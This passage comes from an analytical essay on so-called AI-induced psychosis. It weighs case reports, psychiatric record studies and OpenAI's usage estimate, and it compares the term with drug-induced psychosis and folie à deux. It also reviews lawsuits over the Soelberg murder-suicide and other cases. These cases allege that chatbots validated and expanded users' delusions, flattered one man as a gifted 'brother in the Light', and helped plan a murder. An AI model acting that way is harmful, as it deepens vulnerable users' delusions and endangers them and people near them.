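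All four patients improved when they had less contact with the chatbot, which fits the imposed type of folie à deux. But they all also took an antipsychotic at about the same time, and antipsychotics relieve delusions whatever the cause. The 19-year-old's stability closely followed his injections. The girl had a family history of mood disorder, and after a later episode of depression she was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can cause grandiose delusions on its own.

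The case of the man in his thirties is slightly better evidence. Later in his recovery, he stopped olanzapine against medical advice while still limiting his chatbot use, and he continued to improve. But he was also staying off psychedelics, and drug-induced psychosis often passes with time.

The woman's relapse is evidence against this. By then ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. She may have needed a chatbot to start believing that her brother was in contact, but not to believe it again. Or lack of sleep and the stimulant may have been enough both times. Jaswant Singh Chail likewise went on experiencing his chatbot companion in hospital until he had begun antipsychotic treatment.

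A fairer test would change one thing at a time, as the doctors in Kozhikode tried to do with the mother and son. When it is safe to wait, doctors could take away the chatbot for a few days before starting an antipsychotic. They would also have to remove the saved conversations, because a patient who can reread them hasn't been fully separated from the chatbot. The 19-year-old's plan included deleting his chat history and turning off the chatbot's memory. Quick recovery would suggest that the chatbot had been sustaining the delusion. Failure to recover would be harder to interpret, since secondaries of the communicated type also keep the delusion after separation.

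### Hospital records

Case reports can't show how common this is, because doctors tend to publish the striking cases. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark instead searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Fortune, 2026) for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to PsyPost, they found relevant notes on 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 whose delusions had got worse. Aarhus University's *New research* lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the other common problems.

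Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They covered 215,712 patients over more than three years and found 28, or 0.013%, whose psychosis appeared to have worsened through chatbot use. They then sorted the 28 by the four roles in Flathers and colleagues' scheme:

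- In 18, the chatbot made existing symptoms worse.
- In six, it was the subject of the delusion.
- In three, it seemed to bring on symptoms in someone previously healthy.
- In none did it help to write the delusional story.

The remaining patient fitted none of the roles. The count of zero for collaboration is surprising, since the donated logs contain many theories that user and chatbot worked out together. Doctors' notes seldom reproduce a patient's conversations, so this kind of collaboration would be easy to miss. The three cases in which a chatbot was an apparent trigger are relevant to a question Nielsen and Osler left open, whether a chatbot can cause lasting psychosis in someone without major risk factors. But staff inferred the trigger from notes, which may omit earlier symptoms or how long the psychosis lasted.

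Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who used AI harmlessly and 8 of another 28 whose delusions featured AI but whose notes did not mention chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask more about recent habits when a patient has just become psychotic, and so hear more about chatbots.

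Both searches probably missed many cases, since they could find only patients whose chatbot use had been written down. They may also have included some patients whose illness would have got worse anyway.

### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of weekly users, covers far more people, about 560,000. It is a share of everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week, so it measures something different from the 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues reported among psychiatric patients over more than three years, although they say the two figures converge. If both measured psychosis that chatbots had made worse, it would be five times as common among ordinary users in a single week as among psychiatric patients over the whole study period.

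The estimate comes from software that scans conversations, not from diagnoses. If the software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the roughly 800 million weekly users, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. The software could also miss people who are psychotic but don't write about it. Because the figure is weekly, adding up several weeks would count some people more than once.

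Even an accurate count would include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. Psychosis and mania are common enough that any service with 800 million users will have many users with these conditions. To find out whether the chatbot contributes, OpenAI would need to compare similar users who had received more and less agreeable versions of the same model, and see whether signs of psychosis became more common among those who received the more agreeable version.

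## What "induced" means when it is said of a chatbot

Writers on chatbots use "induced" to mean that a chatbot causes psychosis, that it does to a user what the London mother did to her son, or that someone is to blame. If OpenAI ran that comparison and the more agreeable model left more users psychotic, the company would have shown only the first.

In the causal sense, something induces a delusion if the person would not otherwise have formed it or kept it. Drugs can do this even though they have no beliefs. In the folie à deux sense, a deluded person passes the delusion on to someone else. In the agent's sense, someone intends to cause the belief or is responsible for causing it.

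| Source | Causal sense | Folie à deux sense | Agent's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | Yes, at least during intoxication | No | No, unless someone gave it to the person on purpose |
| The London mother | Probably, if her son was deluded | Yes, on the same condition | Doubtful, since she thought the story was true |
| A gaslighter who succeeds | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot | In dispute | Only if it had the delusion first | Perhaps its developer |

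If a man would have believed in a plot for just as long without the chatbot, but its replies made him more frightened, the chatbot worsened his illness without inducing the delusion in the causal sense. Each belief also has to be judged separately, because a chatbot may have led someone who has been paranoid for years to believe that his mother is one of the plotters.

### The dispute over drugs

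Psychiatrists have argued for decades about what it takes to show that a drug induced a psychosis. Poole and Brabbins (1996), in *Drug Induced Psychosis*, complained that the diagnosis had never been defined consistently, and separated several things that doctors called by that name. A drug can produce psychotic symptoms during intoxication, change how an existing illness looks, or bring on a relapse. If "drug-induced psychosis" meant anything more, they argued, it should mean symptoms that begin during intoxication, outlast the drug, and return only if the person takes the drug again.

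Poole and Brabbins found hardly any evidence that such a condition existed. Many papers cited a 1958 monograph on amphetamines by P. H. Connell, but Connell told them it was widely misquoted. He believed he had shown that the symptoms occurred only with intoxication, as measured by urine tests. Poole and Brabbins recommended dropping the term as "ambiguous and unsustainable", though psychiatrists still speak of substance-induced psychosis.

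Mistaking the cause of psychosis can be dangerous. Poole and Brabbins cite the official inquiry into the care of Christopher Clunis, a man with schizophrenia who did not get adequate treatment and later killed someone. The inquiry found that, among other errors, staff had uncritically attributed his psychotic symptoms to drugs. A doctor who hears that a psychotic patient has spent a month talking to ChatGPT could blame the chatbot just as uncritically.

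### Timing, dose and stopping

A chatbot can only have induced a delusion if the person used it before the delusion began, and that order can be hard to establish. Poole and Brabbins give three reasons why drug use and relapse might occur together. Patients may take drugs to treat the first signs of a relapse or because illness has impaired their judgement, or the drugs may provoke the relapse. Each could apply to chatbots. A woman who senses that something is wrong might ask a chatbot for reassurance, and a man who is already manic might type all night because he can't sleep.

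Transcripts help establish timing because they date every message and preserve its text, whereas a urine test can detect a single small dose of amphetamine for up to about two days. But an illness can begin well before the first odd message.

Dose is more of a problem. If a drug causes psychosis, people who take more of it should generally be more at risk. The number of messages is a poor measure of exposure to a chatbot, since a thousand messages about tax returns are probably less likely to cause psychosis than a thousand about a conspiracy. Counting the replies that endorse a delusion would be better. But a sicker user makes more delusional statements for the chatbot to endorse, so this "dose" would rise with the illness even if the replies had no effect. Randomly assigning users to different versions of a model would avoid this problem, because illness could not influence which version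 they got.

The next test is whether the delusion ends when exposure stops. A drug eventually leaves the body (traces of cannabis can take six weeks), but a user can remember a conversation indefinitely. So if a delusion persists after someone stops using a chatbot, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot did not cause it. If the delusion returns when the person uses the chatbot again, that is stronger evidence, but only if other things have stayed the same, and they had not for the woman who believed she could contact her dead brother.

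Telling a trigger from something that made matters worse requires a record of how the person was beforehand. Terry Tong and colleagues, in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list four kinds of case that reports may be mixing together:

- a psychotic illness that takes its themes from AI
- a psychosis that AI-related stress sets off in a vulnerable person
- an exaggerated idea that a chatbot reinforces in someone who is not psychotic
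- a psychosis arising from a mood disorder, with AI as its theme

In the second, the chatbot induces psychosis in the causal sense. In the first and last, it may have supplied only the subject matter. They conclude that existing reports are not enough to tell the four apart reliably.

### A drug has nothing to say

Unlike a drug, a chatbot can supply the content of a delusion, such as the belief that the neighbours have been moving the bins. Amphetamine can make two people paranoid, but it doesn't give either of them a particular belief. The user also has to understand the chatbot's reply for it to have this effect, so the same reply in a language they couldn't read would do nothing, whereas amphetamine works even on people who don't know what they have taken.

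Chat transcripts give researchers a kind of evidence that they can't get from drugs. If an unusual detail appears in a chatbot's reply and only later in the user's own account, the reply is its likely source, although the user may have mentioned it in an earlier conversation. Tracing a detail to a chatbot also doesn't show that the user would have been well without the chatbot. The looms in James Tilly Matthews's delusions came from somewhere too, but that doesn't show that their source made him ill.

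Because a chatbot influences people through the content of its messages, a later message may also undo the effect of an earlier one by contradicting it. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a correction removed the increase in belief, although a delusion may resist correction. In this respect a chatbot is more like a human inducer than a drug, since nobody can talk a person out of being intoxicated. The comparison with drugs is still better at showing that a cause needs no beliefs.

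### What to call it

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler object that "AI-induced psychosis" implies too simple a cause. At worst, they write, the term is like "job loss psychosis", which would caricature how people become ill. Citing a 2024 paper by Bramness and colleagues, they add that the person's predispositions seem to play a part even in drug-induced psychosis.

Predisposition is a good reason to avoid suggesting that a chatbot acts alone, but it doesn't show that chatbots can't induce psychosis. A match needs oxygen to start a fire, and people still say that the match started it. If predisposition doesn't rule out the term "substance-induced psychosis", it can't by itself rule out the equivalent term for chatbots. The better objection is that the evidence that chatbots induce psychosis is much weaker than the evidence that substances do.

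Nielsen and Osler also suggest that if chatbots could produce psychosis from nothing, we might expect far more cases. Whether we should depends on how often they did it. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year anyway, which is close to the usual estimates. Among 800 million users, that would be 200,000 people. If chatbots made one more person in 100,000 ill that year, there would be another 8,000 cases, a 4% rise that doctors could easily miss because it would be spread across the whole world. The absence of an obvious epidemic therefore rules out only a large effect.

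Tong and colleagues keep the word "induced" but say they use it "phenomenologically rather than causally", to describe how the cases look. Yet *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* also prefers the term to "AI psychosis" for its "greater etiological precision", which means precision about causes. A reader who sees "induced" in a title will reasonably take it as a claim about causes, even if the text later says otherwise.

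| Name | What it implies | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | A distinct kind of psychosis | If the cases are several familiar illnesses, or not psychosis at all |
| AI-induced psychosis | Without the chatbot, the person would not have become or stayed psychotic | If heavy use was an early symptom |
| AI-amplified psychosis | The chatbot made an existing psychosis worse | If the person was well before, or would have got worse anyway |
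| AI-associated psychosis | Chatbot use and psychosis occurred together | If readers take "associated" to mean "caused" |

"AI-amplified" is also a causal claim, though it sounds cautious, because it implies that the symptoms would have been milder without the chatbot. "AI-associated", the term doctors used for the woman whose brother had died, is safer for a single patient whose history is unclear, but it is uninformative because it would also cover someone whose chatbot use was a coincidence. Once there is evidence of what the chatbot did, describing it is more useful than any of these labels.

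Nielsen and Osler worry that the labels could discourage people from seeking help and lead people to treat an ordinary attachment to a chatbot as a symptom. But they think a provocative name can be useful because it draws attention to the companies. They call chatbots "designed artefacts" and point out that companies choose their tone, memory and persona.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Several lawsuits now ask courts to hold those companies responsible. The best-known ones concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. Police said that in August 2025 he beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself (Fortune, 2025). According to Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, his mental health had been declining since 2018 and he had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o.

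In December 2025, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued it in federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes both complaints. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built it into a universe. Lyons alleges that it "created and expanded on a delusional world" that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe".

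The two accounts differ on who started it. In terms of Pronier's seed and soil, Soelberg supplies the seeds and the chatbot is the soil in the bank's version, while in Lyons's version the chatbot supplies at least some of the seeds. The bank's version could be true of some beliefs and Lyons's of others.

One exchange that Hagens Berman reproduces from the lawsuit supports Lyons's version. Soelberg wrote that he had "kept resisting" the chatbot's repeated statements that he was a genius with supernatural powers of observation. ChatGPT addressed him as "my brother in the Light" and described him as the one person in a thousand who would stop and see the hidden purpose of some equipment overhead. If he remembered the earlier messages correctly, the chatbot introduced the idea and he resisted it for a while, like the secondary in the communicated type of folie à deux. But this is his own recollection,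 in a passage that lawyers selected. It is also about his gifts, while the belief most relevant to the killing was that his mother was trying to kill him. Tracing the origin of that belief would require the first message that described her as an enemy.

Lyons's complaint alleges that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT. This applies the causal sense of "induced" to deaths instead of a delusion. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) likewise summarises the bank's suit as alleging that the AI was responsible for "inducing" Soelberg to kill. A chatbot could help cause a killing without inducing the delusion behind it, for instance by making an existing delusion seem more urgent. It could also induce a delusion that the person never acts on.

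No court has found that ChatGPT caused either death. In February 2026 a judge coordinated the bank's suit with eleven others, over the bank's opposition, and the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned. In April the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit, deciding only that it need not wait for the state one. Hagens Berman lists this ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", though it did not assess the strength of the case. In late November 2026 the firm still listed the federal suit as active, and that ruling was the latest entry in its timeline.

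Seeborg's reasoning bears on causation. Courthouse News reports that he noted that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. A court could therefore find that its encouragement caused one death but not the other, even though the same man read the same replies.

### Other lawsuits

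Other plaintiffs mostly describe a chatbot that confirmed delusions or made them worse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint by a woman who says her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, harassed her. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o "validated whatever delusion users presented to it". Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a suit alleging that the chatbot fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him.

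The lawyers who asked for the California cases to be coordinated went further, writing that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". Later in the same memorandum, which is included with the San Francisco Superior Court's order, they described the risk more carefully, as worsening existing problems or contributing to new ones. These are one side's arguments, and the judge who granted coordination did not assess them.

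OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death in a related case, the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that he had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI could make a similar argument about Soelberg's earlier illness. But a history of illness doesn't settle whether a chatbot made a difference, just as a history of heart disease doesn't rule out a particular drug as a cause of a heart attack.

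### Responsibility without belief

None of the legal claims in the two Soelberg suits requires the chatbot to believe or intend anything. They include strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care. The state of mind of people at OpenAI can still be relevant, because the claim that OpenAI failed to warn users depends, as Seeborg noted, on what the company knew or should have known about the risk.

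In another case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court could accept or reject this defence without considering whether ChatGPT has beliefs.

Courts are less certain to treat a chatbot as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, but Futurism explains that such claims are difficult when the person who suffered the distress has died, so we can't infer from the ruling whether a chatbot can intend harm. The parties settled in January 2026 without a trial.

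Social media is a closer precedent for liability, since a feed holds no beliefs about its users. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, and in June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner (2026) cautions that courts may treat language models differently and that appeal courts have not yet resolved the main legal questions.

A developer can be answerable for a delusion that it neither held nor meant to cause, but only if it caused the delusion or helped to cause it. A plaintiff who uses "induced" in the agent's sense therefore still has to address the evidence about timing and prior illness. Regulators could demand better testing without proof of harm in any particular case, because a risk can be worth reducing before that proof exists.

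The folie à deux sense of "induced" is a poor guide to responsibility. A human inducer is ill, and people don't usually blame someone for sincerely passing on a delusion. If a chatbot were a deluded partner, it would be less blameworthy, if anything, but that wouldn't settle whether to blame the company that chose how readily it agrees.

### One patient

If the inducer is a chatbot, the doctor has only one patient to treat. The doctor can ask to see the conversations and agree with the patient on limits to further use, but only the developer can change the model.

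The doctor also can't rely on separating the user from the chatbot as a treatment, because the user may have had a psychotic illness before using it. Poole and Brabbins argue that the cause may not matter for treatment if symptoms persist and a patient can't be persuaded to give up drugs, and that it is ethically questionable to separate such patients from those with "real" mental illness. The same reasoning applies to a patient who won't give up a chatbot.

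A relative could come to share the user's belief, which would make the two of them a possible case of folie à deux in the ordinary sense, with the user as the inducer. The delusion may also be about someone the user lives with, as Soelberg's was. That person may need protection even if they don't need treatment.
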